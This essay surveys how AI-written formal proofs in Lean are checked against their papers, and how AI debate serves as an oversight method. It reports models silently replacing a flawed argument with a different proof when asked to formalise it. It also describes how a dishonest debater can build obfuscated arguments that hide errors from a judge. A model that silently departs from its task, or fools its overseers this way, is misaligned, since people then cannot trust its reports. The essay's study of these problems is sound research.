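Not everyone can check a proof of this size. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He compiled the code and ran comparator on that machine, and the proof passed.

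The Fermat proof has 13.4 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and took nearly 20 times as long to compile. Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's developers, counted 60,475 files. The median file has 63 lines, compared with 186 in Mathlib. Ullrich (2026) thinks the files are short because the software that coordinated Claude's work gave each significant theorem its own file and kept statements apart from proofs. This suited the agents, but Buzzard found Lean sluggish when he moved between files, even on a computer with 500 gigabytes of memory. He found it easier to explore the proof through web pages that Anthropic had generated from the code.

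Anthropic counts 29,500 intermediate theorems in the Fermat proof. Buzzard had been 99.9 per cent sure that the existing proof was right, and wrote that mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" new about the theorem from the formal version. He valued it as evidence that AI systems can now formalise thousands of pages of published mathematics in days. The Riemann hypothesis had no earlier proof, so confidence in the result depended much more on the computer check.

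Compiling takes most of the computation because Lean has to run all the instructions that build the proofs. Checking the finished export takes far less. For the Riemann proof, nanoda used about 37 hours of processor time, counting each thread separately, and con-leche used about three and a half. The inequalities in the Kepler proof took around 5,000 hours. Sutherland estimates that checking the downloaded export with con-leche takes about 50 gigabytes of memory, while running the full comparator test takes 100 gigabytes and much more time.

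In October 2026 de Moura mentioned a larger project, with more than 50 million lines, and proposals for mathematical libraries with over a billion. If time and memory use grew in proportion to the number of lines, con-leche would check a billion lines in a little over three hours on 64 threads, but would need about three terabytes of memory. De Moura warned that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to projects of this size. His team is working on a more compact export format and on incremental checking, so that external checkers don't have to start from the beginning each time.

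## What a passed computer check leaves unverified

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because experts had vetted Mathlib's two-line statement of it before anyone had a proof, and Alpöge released no paper that readers could mistake for what Lean had checked. Many other AI-written formal proofs come with a statement written by a model and a prose version of the argument in a paper. For these, after Lean accepts the code, people still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they care about and that the formal proof matches the written one.

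### Code that proves something else

When a mistake makes a statement false, as in Buzzard's two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, it can be noticed because every attempt to prove the statement fails. Mistakes that leave a statement true but weaker than the intended theorem are harder to notice, because the proof succeeds.

In OpenAI's October release, 290 results came with Lean code. Buzzard reports on Xena that for around 38 of them, or 13 per cent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, and Buzzard's impression is that the company released the collection before some of the formal proofs were finished. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers even that an impressive achievement,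 but the proof of the conjecture itself is only in prose, so someone has to referee it like any other paper.

Anyone who compares the two statements can see that a corollary is not the conjecture. Other differences involve only a single symbol. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) mentions a formal version of one Erdős problem that required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0. In another case, the AI prover Aristotle found a trivial proof of the formal statement of Erdős Problem 124, because that statement was weaker than what Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mismatch until the proof turned out to be so easy.

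*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's public collection of open problems stated in Lean, sorts such mistakes into five kinds.

| Where the mistake arises | Example |
|---|---|
| Lean's syntax | Missing brackets change the meaning of an expression |
| Lean's conventions | Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 |
| Translation | "For some" replaces "for every", or a condition goes missing |
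| Later literature | Authors copy a typo from one paper to the next |
| The original source | The text is wrong, or does not say what its author meant |

Knowing Lean well protects a translator against only the first two, because avoiding the last two requires knowing what the problem was supposed to be.

By 2 October 2026 the collection held 3,604 statements, and contributors had merged 511 corrections, about one for every seven statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports these figures and describes errors in its own statements too. People wrote and reviewed formal versions of 50 theorems from this leading journal, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven more cases the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was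 false. The team corrected its mistakes before releasing the dataset, and nobody has reported another since.

A model can catch a mistake in a statement written by a careful person, but models are less dependable when checking their own statements. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three wrong statements that survived several rounds of an AI agent's own checks. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever more drastic rewrites of the proof, until a person constructed counterexamples. The paper recommends rechecking the statement after repeated failures. This helps only when the statement is false, because a statement that is too weak causes no failures.

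The fact that a formal statement compiles is only weak evidence that it is the right one. In *Magenta* (2026), a model produced formal statements for 30 competition problems, and about two-thirds of them compiled. A second model judged that 67 per cent of those did not match the problem. The second model may have been too strict, but even a much lower figure would be bad. Tao warned in February 2026 that subtle errors in a formal statement can let someone prove a claim "on a technicality", especially if an AI system wrote the statement as well as the proof.

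### Definitions as a point of failure

Fermat's Last Theorem can be formally stated in two lines because Mathlib already defines whole numbers, addition and powers. The Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, needs the cycle class map, which Mathlib does not yet have. A proposed formal statement of the conjecture therefore relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code.

The file that states Axiom's classification of finite simple groups draws on over 250,000 lines in more than 900 files, but only the 5,600 or so lines of definitions need checking. Buzzard's best evidence that these definitions are correct was that Axiom's code proves the theorem. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the library had the wrong definition of the Monster, the largest of the sporadic groups, the real Monster would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem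 would be false and the proof would fail.

A definition that is too broad would not make the proof fail. If one of the eighteen infinite families included some groups that are not simple, every finite simple group would still be on the list, but the theorem would be weaker than intended. If a family accidentally included every finite group, the proof would be trivial. The 43.1 million lines suggest that Axiom's agents found no such shortcut, but they do not rule out a smaller error of the same kind. A successful proof is therefore good evidence that the definitions are not too narrow, but much weaker evidence that they are not too broad.

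Even a perfect translation of a problem's official wording may not capture the question people wanted answered. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's proof seemed to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. The official problem has a version that allows a smooth outside force, and OpenAI solved that version. Lean can't resolve this kind of disagreement, so mathematicians have to settle it among themselves.

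### How a wrong proof becomes a correct one

Suppose now that the formal statement is exactly right. It is tempting to conclude that the paper's argument is right too, since Lean has checked "the proof". Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show why this does not follow. Their simplest example is the theorem that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof. It says that p has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, so that

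p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²,

and that p is therefore nonnegative because both factors are. Putting x = 0 into the original formula gives 1, but the factorised version gives −1, so the factorisation is wrong. The claim about the factors is wrong as well, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1.

They asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into a Lean proof that compiles. The model returned a proof that uses the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in which the squared factor is never negative and the other is nonnegative when x ≥ −1. Lean accepted it. The theorem is true and the formal proof is sound, but the argument the user wanted to check is still wrong.

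A model can drop a correct argument in the same way. Bastounis and colleagues supplied a valid proof that if A is a symmetric matrix (a square table of numbers that is unchanged when rows and columns swap places), the diagonal entries of A² add up to at least zero. Their proof first changes coordinates so that A has zeros everywhere off its diagonal. The model skipped this step and used the fact that the sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of A, which cannot be negative. That is arguably a better proof, but the author can't learn from it whether the change of coordinates was done properly.

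The usual procedure for autoformalisation explains both results. A model drafts a formal proof using the written one as a guide, runs Lean, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. This checks that the draft proves the statement, but not that it follows the written proof. If the written proof contains an error, a faithful translation will never compile, so the model can succeed only by departing from the written proof.

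### Four derivatives or five

OpenAI described its Navier–Stokes code as a formalisation of the results in its paper. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found places where they differ. One is Lemma 8.6, which is about a function F of two variables that repeats in both directions and averages to zero. N is the derivative in one particular slanted direction, and N⁻¹ undoes it. The lemma bounds N⁻¹F and its derivatives in terms of the size of F and its derivatives.

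Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest value, ignoring sign, that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches. The paper claims that

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄,

where C depends on m but not on F. The closest result in the Lean code amounts to

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅.

To control m derivatives of the output, the paper needs four extra derivatives of F, while the code needs five.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. Both break F into waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of whole numbers.

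1. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the strength of the wave with frequency k is at most about |k|^(−m−4).
2. Taking m derivatives multiplies this by up to |k|ᵐ, and undoing N multiplies it by up to another |k|, which leaves |k|⁻³.
3. The number of frequencies of size close to r is roughly proportional to r. Adding up all the waves is therefore like adding up r · r⁻³ = 1/r² for r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that sum is finite.

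With three extra derivatives, the terms would be like 1/r, whose sum grows without limit, so four is the smallest whole number for which this method works. The Lean proof instead uses a more general lemma, whose series has terms that shrink like |k|⁻⁴, and that rate requires one more derivative.

The code's estimate is weaker because ‖F‖ₘ₊₅ is at least as large as ‖F‖ₘ₊₄ and can be far larger. For a wave that repeats 1,000 times across the pattern, each further derivative multiplies the size by about 6,300, so the code's bound is worse by that factor, ignoring constants. The same fifth derivative appears in several other lemmas in the code.

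The paper and the Lean proof differ more in how they bound the pressure in Lemma 10.5. The paper uses a published theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform, and its bound involves only the size of the velocity difference between two flows. The Lean proof avoids that theorem, and its bound also involves how quickly that difference changes from place to place. Neither bound simply follows from the other. The Lean proof's bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's holds only at almost every moment.

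### What the mismatches mean

Lean's proof of the Navier–Stokes theorem uses five derivatives where the paper uses four, but it reaches the same final statement. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) see little doubt now that the result is correct, though they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible.

The mismatches do not show that the paper is wrong either, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether it is. The four-derivative estimate looks right, because the count of waves is a standard argument that a specialist could confirm in minutes. But the specialist would be relying on the paper's reasoning, with no support from the Lean check. The same is true of every lemma that has no exact counterpart in the code.

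This matters to people who want to use the lemmas. Suppose a mathematician's method applies Lemma 8.6 ten times in a row to a function with 45 derivatives to spare. The method works with the paper's estimate, which uses up 40 derivatives, but fails with the weaker estimate in the Lean code, which requires 50. If she cites the paper, she relies on an argument that has not been checked in Lean and that perhaps nobody has refereed. She could cite the Lean version instead, but only for the weaker estimate.

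It is easy to read too much into the paper by Bastounis and colleagues. Villatoro (2026), in *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*, presented it to Spanish readers alongside a much stronger claim, that nobody knows whether the formal proof is correct. Villatoro argued that one conceptual error anywhere in the proof's 423,500 lines would break it, and that only a well-funded team of mathematicians could validate the code. This misunderstands what the kernel does. An agent may well have misunderstood what some lemma was for, but the kernel lets the final proof use that lemma only as the code states it.

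Villatoro's criticism of the prose is better supported. He read the 166-page paper twice and found the ideas convincing but the explanation incomplete in several places. The problem also extends well beyond Navier–Stokes. Avigad and colleagues say many of the papers in OpenAI's October release differ from their Lean code in subtle or significant ways.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

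Bastounis and colleagues also make the theoretical claim that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem", including the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it.

Their argument starts with an imaginary textbook. Its author takes a polynomial p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) with whole-number coefficients and defines n* as the smallest natural number n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(n* + 1) and notes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This identity is school algebra, but r exists only if p = 0 has no solution for some n. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, no such n exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution.

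Lean will accept a translation anyway. Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, for the same reason that Mathlib gives the zeta function a value at s = 1. The code therefore sets n* to 0 and r to 1 without warning, and proves the identity for a number that the textbook never defined.

A faithful translator would have to detect that r does not exist. Bastounis and colleagues show that no program can always do this. They use the known result that for any program there is a polynomial, with nine unknowns besides n, that has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. With this polynomial, r exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Even a machine that could decide whether any given program stops on any given input could not always settle this, because there are infinitely many inputs to check. Definitions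 that alternate "for every" and "there is" more times make the task harder, without limit.

The mathematics is mostly an application of well-established results, and there is little reason to doubt it. Its relevance to translation is more doubtful. The theorem is about a translator that must handle every polynomial correctly, and it doesn't establish how often ordinary texts cause trouble. Programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop, even though Turing proved that no general method can decide this for every program. Similarly, an author who writes "the smallest n such that" has normally shown that such an n exists, and a referee would ask if not. The textbook in the example skipped a piece of mathematics, and a human translator would get stuck at the same place.

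The theorem also assumes that the translator always gives either a faithful translation or a verdict that none is possible. The theorem does not apply to a translator that may also reply "the text does not show that this number exists", or to one that adds the existence of n* as a visible assumption and leaves the reader to judge it. Bastounis and colleagues say that a translator will have to admit ignorance in many cases. Their example still shows that revising a draft until Lean accepts it cannot guarantee a faithful translation, since Lean's default values can hide a gap that a careful reader would question.

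Failures in practice have had simpler causes. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote forum comments from people who examined the results. Meta said it had formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find a formalised statement in it without a fatal error. Brian Nugent reported that the system had proved exactly those parts of an algebraic geometry book that were already in Mathlib. Meta had relied mainly on other AI models to check that the translations were faithful. These comments cover only a few of the books, but Lean experts found the errors quickly, which they could not have done if the errors had depended on undecidable questions.

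### Linking each written lemma to a formal one

Mathematicians who formalise long proofs often keep a blueprint, a map showing which definitions, lemmas and theorems depend on which others. It also marks which items Lean has checked. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) gives the example of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, for which Tao and his collaborators used a blueprint to divide the work among many people, some of whom knew only their own lemma.

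*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), about a project to formalise a result connected with quantum computing, warns that an item marked complete may link to a weaker version of the intended result or to a helper lemma that assumes something unproved. One script confirms that every linked lemma exists, and another searches for suspicious names and for notes in which an agent has labelled its own work unfaithful. People then have to decide whether each flagged condition belongs in the statement.

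*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called LeanTrail. For each definition, lemma and theorem in a mathematical paper, LeanTrail picks out the 20 most similar items in the Lean code, and a language model judges whether any of them means the same thing. A separate program, which doesn't use a language model, checks whether the proof is complete. The model can therefore misjudge a statement, but it can't make an unproved lemma count as proved.

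One mismatch it found shows how small the difference can be. A paper on sets of whole numbers proves a bound with a constant c that is the same for every set. The Lean version introduces c after the set:

- Paper: there is a c > 0 such that, for every set A, the bound holds.
- Lean: for every set A, there is a c > 0 such that the bound holds.

The two sentences contain the same words in a different order. In the second, c may shrink from one set to the next, which can make the bound nearly worthless.

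Venturim and colleagues tested LeanTrail on 98 items from three projects and found that it classified about 92 per cent correctly with either of two models. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, about 18 per cent of the items that LeanTrail reported as fully formalised were not. With GPT-6 Sol, LeanTrail made no such errors, but it recognised only about half of the fully formalised items because it objected to harmless differences such as a rounded threshold. Only seven of the 98 items were fully formalised, so these rates are rough. For a reader who plans to build on a lemma, GPT-6 Sol's excessive caution is much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash's false approvals.

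*PaperFormalizer* (2026) lets the translator ask questions, an option that the theorem about polynomials leaves out. When a sentence has more than one sensible reading and the context does not settle it, the system stops and asks the paper's author which one is meant. Its developers tried it on one of their own papers, about estimating the effects of treatments in extreme events, and found that five of the seven results did not hold as printed. In one case, the system constructed an example in which the paper's formula gave 3/2 but the true value was 3/4, because the proof needed an assumption that the paper had not made.

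The authors accepted weaker versions of the faulty results, and Lean then verified all seven. Along the way, the system spelled out 94 readings that the text had left implicit and raised four questions that only the authors could answer, such as whether a certain constant may depend on the sample size. This worked because the authors knew what they had meant, but there may be nobody to ask if a model wrote the paper.

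Matching the statements of lemmas doesn't check the reasoning between them. *ProofFlow* (2025) turns every step of a written proof into a small formal lemma and records which earlier steps it may use. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) splits proofs from Euclid's *Elements* into segments for a similar purpose. Splitting the wrong proof about the cubic into steps would make the claim that p(x) equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² a separate lemma, which Lean would reject. But a model formalising the proof could still correct the factorisation without reporting the change, so *FaithSieve* (2026) counts a formal result as strong evidence for a written step only if it is about that step and states it faithfully.

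On short proofs this can work well. *LeanSide* (2026) reports a test on 137 student proofs, averaging about eight steps each, that experts also marked. The system rarely passed a faulty proof, but it found fault with 15 of the 56 that were fully correct. At that rate, readers of a paper with hundreds of steps would have many false alarms to sort through. The method might still be worth the effort for papers like OpenAI's. Once Bastounis and colleagues had told GPT-6 Astra which estimates worried them, it took about three minutes to describe each of the two Navier–Stokes mismatches, although checking its answers by hand was slow and delicate.

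Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof translates in the opposite direction, from code to prose. Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating back leaves the same problem in reverse, because someone then has to establish that the prose matches the code. An error in such a guide cannot invalidate the theorem, but it could mislead anyone who learns the method from it.

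## Whether a long argument can be checked without reading all of it

Lean's kernel checks every line of a formal proof, however long, but nobody will do the same for a natural-language proof of 60,000 pages. People who want to rely on such a proof can read only a small part of it, so they need to know how much they can conclude about the rest from that part.

### Reading steps at random

If one step in a proof of n steps is fatally wrong, a reader who checks m steps at random has an m/n chance of finding it. In a 10,000-step proof, checking 100 steps gives her a 1 per cent chance, and she would have to check 9,500 for a 95 per cent chance. A 60,000-page proof has roughly 1.2 million steps, so a random sample of 100 would include the bad step about once in 12,000 attempts.

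Random reading works much better when errors are common. If k of the n steps are wrong, the chance that m random steps include at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − k/n)ᵐ.

| Wrong steps among 10,000 | Chance that 100 random steps include one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

Finding no errors in a random sample of steps shows that errors are rare, but not that there are none. If 300 random steps are all correct, the reader can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the steps are wrong. A 10,000-step proof could still contain almost 100 errors, and one may be enough to invalidate it. The referees for the proof of the Kepler conjecture were in much the same position after their spot checks.

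### Making one error show up everywhere

Computer scientists got around this limit by changing the proof itself. In *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) start from the problem of "very long mathematical proofs", such as those of the four-colour theorem and the classification of finite simple groups. They show how to convert any formal proof into a "transparent" one, which a computer can check by looking at a few random places. The checking time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the proof's length. For a proof of a billion symbols, the base-2 logarithm is about 30.

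The conversion spreads every error across nearly the whole text. In a simplified version, an author claims that each of the numbers a₁, …, a₁₀₀₀ is 0 or 1, but one of them is 7. A checker who looks at two of the numbers at random has a 0.2 per cent chance of finding the 7, so the author has to supply more than the numbers themselves.

1. Everyone agrees to calculate with remainders after division by the prime 1,000,003, so a variable x has 1,000,003 possible values.
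2. The author finds the polynomial A, of degree at most 999, that passes through the list, so that A(1) = a₁, A(2) = a₂ and so on. He writes out its value at every x.
3. A number a is 0 or 1 exactly when a(a − 1) = 0. The author's claim is therefore that A(x)(A(x) − 1) is zero for x = 1, …, 1000. This is true exactly when

   A(x)(A(x) − 1) = Z(x)Q(x)

   for some polynomial Q, where Z(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 1000). The author writes out the values of Q too.
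4. The checker picks a random x, looks up A(x) and Q(x), and tests the equation.

Because of the 7, no choice of Q makes the two sides the same polynomial. Both sides have degree at most 1,998, and two different polynomials of that degree can agree at no more than 1,998 points. The two sides therefore differ for at least 99.8 per cent of the possible values of x. The checker still looks up only two numbers, but now almost always catches the error, wherever it was in the list.

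The rules of a formal proof are more complicated than "0 or 1", so Babai and colleagues first turn the check into a puzzle about colouring a network, in which only certain pairs of colours may be neighbours, and then turn the colours into values of polynomials. Their checker must also test that the author's tables come from polynomials of low degree, because the author could otherwise fill in whatever values would pass. A few errors in the tables may get through, but a simple procedure can correct them. An accepted text therefore shows that the theorem has a proof, although the text may contain errors.

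The statement of the theorem needs the same kind of encoding. Babai and colleagues point out that without it, the text could be a correct proof of a slightly different theorem, and a checker that looks at only a few places would not detect the difference. The conversion also lengthens a proof of N symbols to about N^(1+ε), where ε can be any positive number, but a smaller ε makes each check slower. Ignoring constant factors, an ε of 0.1 turns a billion symbols into about eight billion.

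A year later, other researchers proved the PCP theorem, named after "probabilistically checkable proofs". They showed that a checker can reject a wrong proof 99 per cent of the time by reading a fixed number of symbols, however long the original proof was.

None of this works on prose. In the example, the rule "a(a − 1) = 0" makes sense at x = 54,321 even though the list has only 1,000 entries, and nearly all of the checker's power to catch errors comes from testing the rule at such extra points. A natural-language proof with 1,000 steps has no step 54,321 for a referee to judge. Encoding the words of the proof would protect them against misprints but wouldn't test whether one sentence follows from another. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that the PCP theorem is false for computations that consult a "black box", something that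 gives answers by a process nobody can write down, and it treats human judgement as a black box.

Someone has to formalise the proof first, and then a kernel can usually check all of it. Con-leche took just over three minutes to check the Riemann proof. Random checking becomes useful only when a formal proof is too large for a kernel to check in full.

Some long arguments can be checked without reading all of them. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, called clauses. If none does, the solver can prove this by resolution, which has a single rule that derives "y or z" from "x or y" and "not x or z". Such a proof can be exponentially longer than the list of clauses. Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*, describe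 a way to check one without reading it. A small trusted program sends random questions to two untrusted programs that hold the proof, and compares their answers. The time the trusted program needs depends almost entirely on the length of the list of clauses.

Czerner and colleagues tested the method on problems with up to 250 variables and 1,688 clauses. The trusted program ran several orders of magnitude faster than an ordinary checker, and its advantage grew with problem size. But the untrusted programs took about 150 times as long as a standard solver. The guarantee also requires that the untrusted programs do not adapt their answers to each other's questions, which the trusted program cannot verify. The researchers therefore recommend the method as protection against faults but not against deliberate cheating. Lean's logic is far more complicated than the single rule of resolution, so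 a version for Lean proofs would probably be much harder to build.

### Letting two models argue

For arguments written in prose, researchers have mostly looked for better ways to choose which step a person reads. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in short statements while a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Later papers call the two systems Alice and Bob. A debate about a long proof might go like this.

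1. Alice claims that the main theorem follows from Lemmas 1 to 10.
2. Bob disputes Lemma 7.
3. Alice replies that Lemma 7 follows from two textbook facts and a bound on page 200, applied with n = 50.
4. Bob accepts the textbook facts but says that the bound does not cover n = 50.
5. Alice insists that it holds for every n above 10.
6. The judge turns to page 200 and reads "for every n above 100". Bob wins.

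The judge has settled a dispute about the whole proof by reading one line. If every claim rests on ten smaller ones, six rounds lead from the theorem to one of a million steps. A judge who chose a step at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the same one. Debate does better because Bob knows which of the ten smaller claims to pick in each round.

The mathematical results of 2018 showed that a judge with modest computing power could settle questions whose full written argument would be exponentially long, provided both debaters played perfectly. The results assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so Bob could always tell which of the ten lemmas was false.

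### When neither side can find the flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics questions. They had improved the rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from dodging questions or changing the meaning of their words. After all these changes, a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even when both sides knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

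Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Fast tests show that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows what those are. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She picks some number X and argues:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X, apart from itself.

Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. If he guesses, Alice splits the claim he chose into two claims about smaller ranges, and he has to guess again. After many rounds, the range is narrow enough for the judge to check, and it almost certainly contains no factor, so Alice wins the debate even though her original claim was false.

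Bob can also offer a proof that the fast test is reliable. Alice can then answer as he did, by saying that some step is wrong but she does not know which. The judge hears the same complaint about both arguments. Every step he checks in Bob's proof is correct, and so is nearly every step he checks in Alice's.

Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge might be able to tell the honest argument from the dishonest one in this example, because a proof about a test looks different from a search for factors. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw in the dishonest ones except to go through every claim. The honest ones were also long, with around 30 claims before the debaters had worked out half the argument. To rule for the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single small claim, which Barnes and Christiano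 thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

They also describe how to build such an argument. The debater starts from the answer to be defended and chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater then argues for that claim in the same way, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, some of the claims will almost certainly be false, but each one looks like something an honest debater would say.

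A language model that writes a very long proof can produce an argument like this without any intention to deceive. It picks lemmas that would help and seem likely to be true, then builds on them. If it gets one step in a thousand wrong, a 10,000-step proof contains about ten errors, but the model cannot locate them. A second model with similar training may not be able to either. The author can truthfully claim that each step is 99.9 per cent likely to be right, and the critic can truthfully claim that the proof almost certainly contains an error. A judge who checks 100 random steps will find no errors about 90 per cent of the time, which is the same result he would get from a sound proof.

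This situation is worse than the RSA example in one respect. Bob has a fast test that shows the conclusion is false, but for an open problem neither model can determine in advance whether the theorem is true, so there may be no error for the critic to find.

A critic can often find the flaw in a long argument. People using AI models found problems in Masullo's 940 pages within about eight hours. However, nobody exposed the error in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for about a decade, though the proof was only a few pages long. Nobody knows which case is more typical of the errors that remain in a long AI-written proof after many rounds of checking.

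### Writing out every step

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids the problem with "doubly-efficient" debate, in which Alice writes out the complete argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob reads all of it and names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. Alice can no longer hide an error behind a vague claim about thousands of cases. To defend her claim about RSA-2048 by trying every possible factor, she would have to write out around 10³⁰⁸ divisions, which is impossible.

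The judge has to examine only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than carrying out the argument once, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. One of the paper's main theorems has a Lean proof.

The method assumes that a complete argument in small steps exists and that Alice can produce it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why she may not be able to. An argument may be fairly short in a form an AI system can judge but far too long to write down in a form people can judge. For instance, if the length of the human version were the square of the length of the AI version, 100,000 steps would become ten billion.

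Bob also has to recognise a bad step when he reads one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the models can predict human judgement very accurately. If Bob misses the error, he raises no objection and the proof passes, just as it would if a verifier model wrongly accepted it.

If judges sometimes disagree about a step, the number of human judgements needed grows with K², where K measures how much the final verdict changes when the judges' answers change slightly. Debate saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps. In a proof that needs every step, K can be as large as the number of steps, in which case debate saves no work. The method therefore suits proofs whose steps are so clear that judges practically always agree on them, and such proofs are already close to formal ones.

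### Asking for probabilities instead

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate meant to spare Bob from having to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each of them is to be true. Alice then picks one where she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and at the end a person judges one small claim. Alice gains points if she was right about the direction of Bob's mistake, and more points the larger the mistake was.

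Suppose Alice gives ten lemmas, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is 90 per cent likely to be true. If Alice picks a lemma and says that 90 per cent is too low, she will usually be right, but Bob's estimate was off by only 0.1. If she hides the error again among ten smaller claims, his estimates in the next round will be off by about 0.01. Her reward is close to zero, and her flawed argument fails even though no one has found the flaw.

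The same problem can arise when the proof is sound. If all ten lemmas are true, Bob can still claim that one of them is false and give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Each estimate is off by only 0.1, so an honest Alice also earns very little, even though Bob has rejected a correct theorem.

To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. If an argument needs all ten of its lemmas and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 100 per cent, so ρ is 10.

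Their example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 no matter how many studies there are.

An unstable argument loses the debate even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, because their method cannot distinguish correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones. They name mathematical proofs as a likely example of arguments that depend very precisely on each part. They suggest, as one possibility, requiring Lean proofs for mathematical claims and keeping debate for less exact ones.

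The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. The computing Bob needs grows with 2³𐞥, where q is the number of smaller claims in each round, and for ten claims that factor is about a billion. The proof also shows only that a good enough Bob exists. It constructs Bob with a procedure that nobody can run, because each step requires the right answers. Developers would have to hope that training finds something similar.

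An error can easily survive in a natural-language proof, as one did in the paper itself. An earlier version defined stability slightly differently, using the probability of each claim given the others, which made the proof of the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found the mistake, corrected it and became co-authors. The corrected version is dated July 2026, about a year after the paper first appeared.

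### Why proofs are the hardest case

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) improves on this method. Alice again splits her claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her argument is to mistakes in these smaller claims. If it is too sensitive, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities he works out from the argument's structure, and the debate moves on to that claim. Bob does not need to know which claims are false, and the guarantee holds for every question.

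If Alice's original claim is wrong, one debate with d rounds exposes her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With three rounds, an argument in which each claim rests on 99 others has 970,299 claims at the bottom level.

| How each claim depends on the 99 below it | Value of ρ | Chance that one debate exposes an error |
|---|---|---|
| A majority must be true, and two-thirds are said to be | about 4 | at least 1 in 64 |
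| All must be true | 99 | at least 1 in 970,299 |

For the case in the first row, a few hundred debates would almost certainly expose a false claim. The second row describes a proof, and its figure is the same as a judge would get by reading one step at random.

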